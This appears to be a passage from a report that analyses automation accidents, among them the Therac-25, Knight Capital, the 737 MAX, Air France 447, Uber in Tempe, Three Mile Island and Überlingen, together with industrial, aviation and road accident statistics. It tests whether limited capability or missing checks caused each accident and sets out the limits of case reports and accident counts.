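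AECL had already missed a chance to fit a better check. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a switch, though it could not make the switch fail, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. That November, the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to fit an independent interlock on the turntable and to make the machine end treatment when a dose-rate malfunction occurred. AECL fitted no interlock and only reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three, and four more overdoses followed.

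Insufficient capability was a cause of the Therac-25 overdoses that investigators traced to software, since correct software would have delivered the right dose. The lack of an independent check was also a cause, and the evidence for this is unusually good because the Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 kept blowing whenever new students used it. A physicist found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the error, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt.

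The interlock was also the more general remedy. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. Correcting the Tyler error would not have prevented this overdose. According to an AECL manager, the full set of hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have, but AECL had not yet installed them. Leveson and Turner argue that "there will always be another bug", so blaming such accidents on a software error is misleading.

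Software also acted unchecked at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using one function of SMARS but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, which the function needed in order to stop, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so on the eighth server the signal switched on the old function instead.

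When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into millions, which produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Their monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While looking for the fault, the staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

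A program that counted its trades would have stopped, so the loss passes the capability test. It also passes the oversight test, because the SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have averted the event. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would only have reduced the loss. Having people watch a screen was not enough, since they noticed the problem early but then made it worse. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not examine more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

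On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots were the main check on MCAS, a program that lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the crew lost control. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

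Two switches would have cut power to the motor that MCAS was using. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual and had assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted push within seconds. Indonesian investigators found that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, and they also faulted training and maintenance (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their nine contributing factors as a chain of events that Boeing set off, but that would not have ended in disaster without the other factors.

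The second crash suggests that telling pilots about the switches was not enough either. Boeing and the US regulator had already reminded airlines about them when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had used the switches but could not then adjust the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. After the crew restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

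Both crashes meet the tests for insufficient capability and unchecked autonomous action. A program that compared the two sensors would have recognised that one was wrong, and a limit on how far and how often MCAS could push the nose down would have left the pilots able to fly the aircraft. Boeing eventually made both changes, and the US Congress reformed aircraft certification.

### Capability that ran out

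Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. The two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do.

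The pilots needed to keep the nose and the engine power steady until the airspeed readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped because the computers treated the very low speeds as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed readings became valid and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

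In its final report in 2012, the French investigation bureau, the BEA, named the blocked tubes and the crew's actions as causes, including their failure to recognise the stall. It also criticised the crew's training and the way the cockpit presented the problem. Insufficient capability contributed to the crash on the human side and probably on the machine side. The BEA had studied earlier losses of airspeed readings on similar aircraft, and those crews had kept control. An autopilot that could hold the aircraft steady without airspeed readings would not have needed to hand over to the crew, although designing one would have been harder than training the crew.

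It is less clear that a feasible check would have saved the aircraft. The crew did not respond to the stall warning and might have ignored another warning. A device that overruled them would have had to work when the airspeed readings were wrong, and the airline probably could not have bought one in 2009. The captain might have corrected the mistake if he had been in his seat, but he returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either.

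Uber's test car in Tempe also reached the limit of its ability and relied on a person who was not ready. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it tracked a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each stationary or moving along the next lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although it trained its human operators to expect this.

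The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. She had looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the drive looking towards the bottom of the centre console.

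The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed among the contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation tends to produce. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. Managers seldom watched the camera recordings of operators, but over about ten months they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Macrae adds that staff with safety concerns could not halt the testing.

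The crash passes the capability test with a human driver as the benchmark. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When police recreated the scene at night, an officer driving slowly towards it could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. In Uber's own simulation, its software from September 2018 also identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but that software is too generous a benchmark because Uber had changed it in response to the crash.

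The crash probably passes the oversight test too. Volvo simulated how the car's original emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the same model of car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. Uber and Volvo had considered Volvo's braking system incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems within nine months of the crash. So the check was feasible, though it would have taken time and money.

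### People who overrode a machine that was right

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators reversed a correct automatic action. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

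Emergency cooling pumps started automatically after about two minutes. The operators soon shut one down and cut back the flow from the others. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and their training had emphasised the danger of letting it fill completely. The level was rising, so they thought the reactor had too much water, but it was losing water. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped and nobody was killed, but the reactor never ran again, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion.

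A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded later that year that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. It attributed their mistake to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, among other things. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at a plant of similar design, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and its operators had also cut back emergency cooling too early. They avoided damage because the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve sooner. The result of the capability test therefore depends on whether the Three Mile Island operators are compared with a crew that had the standard training of the time, which might well have made the same mistake, or with a crew that had learned from Davis-Besse, which probably would not have.

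The result of the oversight test is clearer. An interlock could have kept the emergency pumps running until temperature and pressure, which the plant already measured, showed that the water in the reactor was safely below boiling point. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to give operators a similar rule, but the company had not passed it on. However, an interlock would have created a new risk if the operators ever needed to stop the pumps for a reason its designers had not foreseen.

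On the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner over Überlingen in southern Germany followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of correct automated advice. The Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying towards the same point at the same height. The controller, in Zurich, was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had put the main telephone lines out of service and disabled the visual alert that would normally have warned him of a conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own system but could not reach him by telephone.

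The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed their system. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The aircraft collided and all 71 people on board died.

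The German investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had flown against the collision avoidance system's instruction. It also blamed international rules that contradicted each other on what pilots should do in such a case, and managers who had tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night. The capability test is hard to apply here because a well-trained crew could have read the rules either way. The accident comes closer to passing the oversight test. A second controller at the desk, a working alert or a working telephone line would probably have separated the aircraft earlier, and all three were normal equipment or practice elsewhere. A clear rule to obey the collision avoidance system would also have helped. Japan had sought action on this after a near collision in 2001, when one airliner followed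 a controller's instruction against its system's advice and about 100 people were injured.

### The results of the two tests

| Accident | Would a competent actor have avoided the harm? | Would a feasible check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Yes, for the overdoses traced to software: correct software would have given the right dose. | Yes: interlocks on the Therac-20 blocked the error that caused the Tyler deaths. |
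| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes: a program that counted its trades would have stopped. | Yes: a second person could have caught the missed server. An automatic limit would have reduced the loss. |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes: a program that compared both sensors would have detected the fault. | Yes: a limit on MCAS would have left the pilots in control. |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Yes: other crews kept control after losing airspeed readings. | Doubtful: the crew did not respond to the stall warning. |
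| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes: an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. | Probably: Volvo's braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulations. |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Disputed: an earlier crew made a similar mistake. | Probably: an interlock could have kept the emergency pumps running. |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Unclear: the rules for the crew were contradictory. | Probably: a second controller or a working alert would have given more time. |

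Four of the seven cases pass both tests with reasonable confidence, which supports the earlier point that the two causes overlap. The cases also count against any fixed rule about whether a person or a machine should have final control. The 737 MAX pilots needed to be able to overrule MCAS because it was acting on a false reading. At Three Mile Island and Überlingen, people overruled machines that were working correctly. A rule that always gave the machine final control might have prevented those two accidents, but it would also have removed the switches that saved the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash.

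The kind of check mattered as much as whether there was one. People were in a position to intervene in the Therac-25, Knight, 737 MAX and Uber cases, but they lacked information, time, training or attention, and in Knight's case their intervention increased the damage. The best-supported examples of a check that would have worked are devices, namely the Therac-20's interlocks and Volvo's automatic braking. These cases are much stronger evidence for adding automatic limits than for adding a supervisor.

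### What case reports can and cannot show

A good investigation can establish how an accident happened, which statistics cannot. A count of crashes would include Tempe only as one death involving an automated car, while the timeline shows that the software had more than five seconds to recognise a pedestrian and that the operator had almost no time to act on its warning. Investigators can sometimes also test their explanations, as Hager did by reproducing the Therac-25 error.

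The investigations also found missed chances to intervene. In six of the seven cases, a similar failure had already happened and done less harm: overdoses at other clinics, Knight's loss in 2011, the previous Lion Air flight, earlier blockages of airspeed tubes, the incident at Davis-Besse and the near collision over Japan. This suggests that companies and regulators could prevent some disasters by following up smaller failures. But these cases don't show how many similar warnings led to nothing, so they can't be used to estimate how much effort it would take to pursue every warning.

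Such reports also cannot show how often each cause occurs. These seven accidents are famous because they were deadly, expensive or new, and because they were well documented. Studying only severe accidents also makes oversight look worse than it is, because a check that works stops an error before it becomes an accident. Suppose that staff at a plant make 1,000 dangerous errors and its safeguards stop 990 of them. Investigators who study the ten resulting accidents find a safeguard that was missing or failed in every one. They could truthfully report that checks failed in 100% of accidents, even though checks stopped 99% of errors. They would also find an error in all ten cases, but would not learn how many actions the staff carried out correctly.

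Accidents that somebody prevented usually leave no report. The Lion Air crew who switched off the motor are known mainly because the aircraft crashed the next day. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Nobody has published how often an operator braked in time, so the crash alone cannot show whether human supervision of these cars was generally poor or usually worked. Even serious harm can go unrecorded. US government auditors found, according to Leveson and Turner, that the medical device regulator knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

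Hindsight also makes accidents hard to judge, because investigators always know the outcome. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who did not know. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, for example, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", Power Peg being the name of the old function. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them. They look like an obvious warning in hindsight, but the SEC's order does not give the number of similar emails that arrived on ordinary days. Similarly, the Tyler operator's decision to press "proceed" looks reckless only to someone who knows that this malfunction, unlike the earlier ones, meant an overdose.

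One safeguard against hindsight bias is to ask whether anyone had proposed or used the missing check before the accident. The case for the Therac-25 interlock is very strong, since a regulator had asked for one and an older machine already had one. Volvo's braking system was already in the car. The case for an interlock at Three Mile Island is more speculative, because the engineer had proposed a rule for operators, not a device to enforce it. For Air France 447, it is hard to identify any check that was available and would have worked.

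An investigator's job also influences which causes the investigator emphasizes. The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have controls, so its order focuses more on the controls Knight lacked than on why Knight's programmers left a defective function in place. The NTSB has to state a probable cause, and in the Uber case it put the operator first and the company second. Macrae, who did not have to name a probable cause, looked more broadly at the same crash. There was no official investigation of the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how AECL developed and managed the software, so nobody can say how feasible it would have been to make the software reliable.

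## What counts of industrial, aviation and road accidents show

Government agencies in Britain, France and the United States have sorted accidents involving automation by cause. Such counts should show how often each cause occurs, which single investigations cannot. The agencies recorded the stage of work at which a mistake arose, the part or person that failed, or every factor that investigators mentioned. None applied the two counterfactual tests, so their percentages need some interpretation before they can help settle whether limited capability or unchecked action matters more.

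### Machines that followed the wrong instructions

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The analysis first appeared in the 1995 edition of HSE's *Out of control* and is repeated in the 2003 edition. HSE still considers the findings valid. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), the book describes 12 of the incidents in detail, including fatal crushing, amputation, gas releases and a drilling rig that began to list, and summarises the other 22. HSE assigned each incident one primary cause, classified by the stage of work at which it arose. The shares below come from *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

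| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Before engineers build a system, they write a specification of what it must do. If the specification is wrong, a machine can follow it perfectly and still cause an accident. Sheridan and Nadler describe a case at a British chemical plant, where a computer responded to a fault by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls as they were, as its specification required. The fault happened to occur just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. Although every component worked as specified, the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve discharged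 the reactor's contents into the air.

Whether this was a failure of capability depends on the computer's task. The computer was fully capable of carrying out its instructions, but not of running the reactor safely, since a competent operator would have kept increasing the cooling. The accident probably also passes the oversight test, because an independent device that turned on full cooling at a set temperature would have prevented the overheating. But the lack of such a device may also be a gap in the specification. HSE's largest category can therefore include both machines with inadequate instructions and machines with missing checks, so the 44% is not evidence for either side.

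The HSE figures suggest that much of the remedy lies in work done before a system starts running, because about 60% of the failures had causes that were already present by then. Checks during operation might still have helped, since an interlock can stop the effects of a mistake made years earlier. The sample is small, at 34 incidents, and HSE did not pick them at random. Even if it had, the true share due to specification could plausibly lie anywhere between about 29% and 61%.

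Sheridan and Nadler judged whether design, procedures, management or training contributed to each of the 38 failures in their table (their abstract mentions 37), and marked two or more causes for 29 of them. This is good evidence that failures of this kind rarely have a single explanation, but it cannot show how common each explanation is, because the two researchers chose the events for the lessons they offered. The list includes a confusing ballot paper and the remote control of a video recorder. Their categories also do not separate unchecked autonomous action from insufficient capability, because "design" covers both software that malfunctions and a cockpit that fails to warn pilots when the autopilot disconnects.

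### Control rooms in French industry

A much larger count comes from ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* counts 325 accidents in the database up to the end of 2012 that involved the "processing function" of an automated system. This function includes the computers, programs and screens that turn sensor readings into commands, and the people who supervise them. It failed in 275 of these accidents. In the other 50, automation was missing or incomplete, which caused the accident or made it worse.

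The ministry attributed 102 of the 275 failures (37%) to a hardware or software component that failed or malfunctioned, and the other 173 (63%) to monitoring errors by control-room operators, who usually reacted too late or not at all. At first sight, this suggests that human oversight is the weak point in automated plants and that most of the failures happened because supervisors did not do their jobs.

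About half of the monitoring errors, however, were failures to perceive something, and in nearly 80% of those, the information the operator needed was unavailable. So in roughly 70 of the 173 cases, the person blamed for poor monitoring could not have seen the problem on the screen. At one plant, a pressure sensor drifted and hydrogen chloride escaped for ten minutes. The control system had no alarm for that pressure and did not compare the faulty sensor with a second one that measured the same pressure.

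More than a quarter of the monitoring errors were failures to interpret information that the operator had. Too many alarms can cause such failures. The French Ministry of Ecology cites measurements averaging 1,200 to 2,000 alarms a day at North American oil, chemical and energy sites, compared with 150 to 300 under good practice. Wrong decisions were less common, and most of them involved operators who distrusted the automation. Some of these operators overrode it. At one power station, an operator forced a fuel transfer to continue despite two high-level alarms, and the tank overflowed.

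The ministry also looked for root causes, allowing several per accident, and found 314 for the 275 failures. Design and specification, including programming and screen layout, accounted for 45%. Operation, including training, staffing and maintenance, accounted for 46%. An agency that looked at root causes would divide its money about evenly between operators and designers, instead of spending most of it on operators as it would if it looked only at direct causes.

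In this scheme, a monitoring error is a failed check, so the French figures are evidence that human checks often fail. They are weak evidence for adding more checks of the same kind, because a second operator watching the same screen would have lacked the same information. They are better evidence for alarms that report the right measurement and for devices that act without waiting for an operator. After the hydrogen chloride leak, the plant installed an alarm that sounds when the two pressure readings differ.

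One of the 50 cases of missing automation occurred in March 2008, when a refinery pipe leaked for five hours before anyone noticed. It released 478 tonnes of fuel oil, of which 180 reached the Loire estuary. The refinery lacked a leak detector, so this case supports a particular kind of automation, the automatic check. The French analysts found that the missing automation was divided almost equally between safety functions, such as leak detection, and routine process control. About half of the 50 cases are therefore evidence for more automatic checks, and the other half for automating more of the routine work.

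### Pilots and automatic flight

The most detailed count in aviation covers the systems that control an aircraft's path, such as the autopilot and automatic throttle. A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers carried it out for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports of smaller incidents filed by crews and air traffic staff in the United States. It also uses records from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights worldwide.

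The group recorded every factor that the original investigators had identified, so the shares overlap.

| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| A pilot made an error while flying by hand | Over 60% |
| Reliance on automation left pilots less aware of the aircraft's situation | Over 50% |
| Pilots were out of the control loop and unready to take over | Over 50% |
| A pilot selected the wrong autopilot mode | 27% |
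| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | About 25% |
| Equipment malfunctioned | 15% |

Equipment malfunctions are at the bottom of the list, which suggests that broken parts were not the main cause of these crashes. But automation can work as designed and still return control to the crew when they cannot cope. Errors in manual flying tended to occur in the same accidents as difficult transitions from automatic control, poor understanding of the automation and inadequate training. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, since the pilots appear to have missed problems while monitoring the automation and lacked the practice to take over from it.

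The working group credited automation with a significant part in achieving the lowest accident rate in commercial aviation up to that time. Its records also show that pilots were an effective check. A malfunction was a factor in more than half of the 20 major incidents, and in those cases the crews dealt with it and prevented an accident. In some of them, the crew had no written procedure because the designers had not foreseen the failure.

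Many airlines require pilots to call out each change of autopilot mode and confirm it with each other. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group read more than 2,200 observers' accounts of flights and found that crews who followed these procedures correctly still sometimes became confused about the mode. Crews avoided confusion when they knew enough to anticipate what the aircraft would do after each selection. The quality of the check depended on the crew's capability, so it is hard to separate inadequate checking from insufficient capability as causes of the confusion.

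### Cars that a driver must supervise

Road vehicles allow a more direct comparison, because some automated cars require a driver to watch the road and others have no driver. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must pay attention throughout and take over when necessary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles.

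The agency reviewed 956 crashes, as The Washington Times (2024) reported when the investigation closed. It set aside about half of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the records had too little information, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 145, the car left the road where the surface was slippery. In the remaining 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

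The 211 frontal crashes count as capability failures if the benchmark is an attentive human driver, because the car did not respond adequately to something that such a driver would have seen. In 59 crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, about as long as Uber's car had in Tempe. However, Autopilot's limits were known and the driver was there to make up for them, so the crashes also raise the question of why so many drivers did not.

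NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers attentive was too weak for how much Autopilot was allowed to do, and that Tesla had given drivers too much reason to trust the car. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Fourteen people died in those crashes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

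Driver misuse can occur even when drivers respond to warnings. In June 2022, Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* reported the agency's finding that drivers had complied with Tesla's attention alerts in most of the crashes then under review. A driver could satisfy the alerts without watching the road well enough to prevent a crash. In 2020, after a fatal crash in 2018, the NTSB had already criticised Tesla's driver monitoring as ineffective.

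Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 that covered every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient" in certain circumstances. The company issued a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter conditions for using automatic steering. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the update had still crashed.

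Those later crashes do not show that the update failed, because it may have prevented many others. Only a comparison of crashes per mile before and after the update could show whether it did. The information available about individual crashes is also limited. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri highway. Tesla reported in its filing that driver assistance was engaged but withheld other details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car issued a warning or how the driver responded.

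On balance, the Tesla investigation supports both explanations. A more capable car or an attentive driver would have avoided many of the frontal crashes. The investigation gives less support to the idea that a car company can make up for limited capability by asking a person to watch. Restricting Autopilot to roads it could handle would have been a check that did not depend on anyone's attention.

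### Cars without a driver

The best evidence so far, which covers only one company, shows that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. If missing supervision were the main cause of crashes, they should crash more often. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, examined driverless passenger cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. It compared them with human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road, using data up to January 2025.

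Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark at three levels of severity: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types the researchers examined. The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data, but they took the crash data from reports that US regulators require companies to file.

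Earlier evidence was less favorable. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, stated around 2023 that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars driven by people. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the Waymo study's measures exclude minor bumps that injure nobody. The article also blamed faulty software for crashes at other companies, so Waymo's good record does not guarantee that their cars are safe. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a bus because its software misjudged where the bus ended and rejected correct readings from a laser sensor.

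The same article lists more than 750 complaints to NHTSA about Teslas that braked suddenly for no apparent reason. NHTSA later closed its investigation, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it did not rule out a defect. Many complaints can result from a common fault that rarely does harm.

Waymo's record shows that a sufficiently capable car does not need a person watching every manoeuvre. It does not show that checks are unnecessary, because Waymo limits where its cars may drive, has staff who can advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations, and can withdraw the whole fleet if it finds a fault. The study compares Waymo's cars with ordinary human drivers, so it also does not show what effect an attentive supervisor in the car would have. Testing that would require running the same car on the same roads with and without a supervisor.

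Some checks on driverless cars can cause problems. The cars stop when they cannot interpret what is happening around them, which is usually safer than carrying on. But IEEE Spectrum describes about 20 Cruise cars that stopped together after losing contact with their remote operators, causing a large traffic jam of the kind that could delay an ambulance.

Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's crashes also cannot isolate the effect of having a driver, mainly because the NHTSA investigation counted crashes without dividing them by the distance driven, so it does not provide a crash rate. Tesla designed automatic steering mainly for motorways, while the Waymo study covers city streets, where speeds are lower but there are more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's cars also carry more kinds of sensor, and one company maintains them all.

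Road type alone can reverse a comparison between human drivers and a driver-assistance system. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and drive the same distance on each, so they average 2.5. A system used only on motorways has 1.5 crashes per million miles. Its crash rate is 40% lower than the overall human average, but 50% higher than the human rate on motorways.

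Deaths are even harder to compare. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so cars of average safety would average fewer than one death over the study's 56.7 million miles. Waymo's reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but the study covers too few miles to measure it.

Tesla has now begun to remove the driver too. It started commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began reviewing a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no related crashes. Tesla's cars use different sensors and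 software from Waymo's, so Waymo's results cannot show how safe they will be.

### Choosing a single cause

An agency's findings can depend as much on how it assigns causes as on the accidents themselves. In its research plans for 2013, the FAA stated that pilot error was a primary factor in 66% to 75% of all accidents. The working group that reported to it the same year listed handling errors alongside poor awareness, mode confusion and inadequate training. Both descriptions could be true of the same crash, but only the second would lead a reader to look beyond the pilots to the cockpit and the training.

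The widely quoted claim that human drivers cause 94% of crashes has the same weakness. Advocates of self-driving cars often cite NHTSA for it, but according to IEEE Spectrum, the agency explained that the driver's error was the last event in the chain and should not be interpreted as the cause. Bad road design or poor lighting may have come earlier. Selecting the last event tends to put the blame on whoever was at the controls. HSE considered every stage from specification onwards, which may be one reason why it most often named the specification.

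To see how large this effect can be, suppose that out of 100 accidents, 60 pass both counterfactual tests, 25 pass only the capability test and 15 pass only the oversight test.

| Rule for assigning causes | Limited capability | Unchecked action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count every cause | 85% | 75% |
| Name one cause, and choose capability if both apply | 85% | 15% |
| Name one cause, and choose the missing check if both apply | 25% | 75% |

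The accidents are the same in every row, but the share attributed to limited capability ranges from 25% to 85%. Two agencies could publish opposite conclusions while agreeing on the facts of every accident. The range widens as more accidents have both causes.

### Accidents without denominators

Most of these counts also omit the number of flights, miles or operating hours in which an accident could have occurred. The average annual number of French accidents involving automated processing tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The French Ministry of Ecology suggests that the spread of automated control might explain this. The risk per plant did not change if three times as many plants used it, but rose by half if only twice as many did. The database does not record the number of plants in operation, so it does not show whether the risk changed.

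Reporting also differs between industries. Chemical plants account for 54% of the 275 French processing failures. They are highly automated and handle dangerous substances, but the ministry notes that the database also covers this industry more fully than others. The high share may therefore partly reflect closer inspection and more complete reporting.

With a denominator, one can calculate how much a factor changes the risk. Let m be the share of accident flights on which equipment malfunctioned, and n the share of all flights on which it did. The risk of an accident with a malfunction, divided by the risk without one, is then

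relative risk = [m × (1 − n)] / [n × (1 − m)]

The working group's figures include both shares. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents it studied, and observers recorded them as a threat on 20% of ordinary flights. The formula gives a relative risk of about 0.7, which would implausibly mean that malfunctions made flights safer. The two shares are not comparable, because observers could record any malfunction that complicated a flight, even if the crew dealt with it easily, while investigators recorded only those that contributed to the accident. The group had also selected accidents that involved control of the flight path.

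Malfunctions occur on one flight in five and crews nearly always cope with them, but someone who sees only that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of accidents may assume that they are rare and usually disastrous. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group regretted that so few sources record crews' successes in handling malfunctions.

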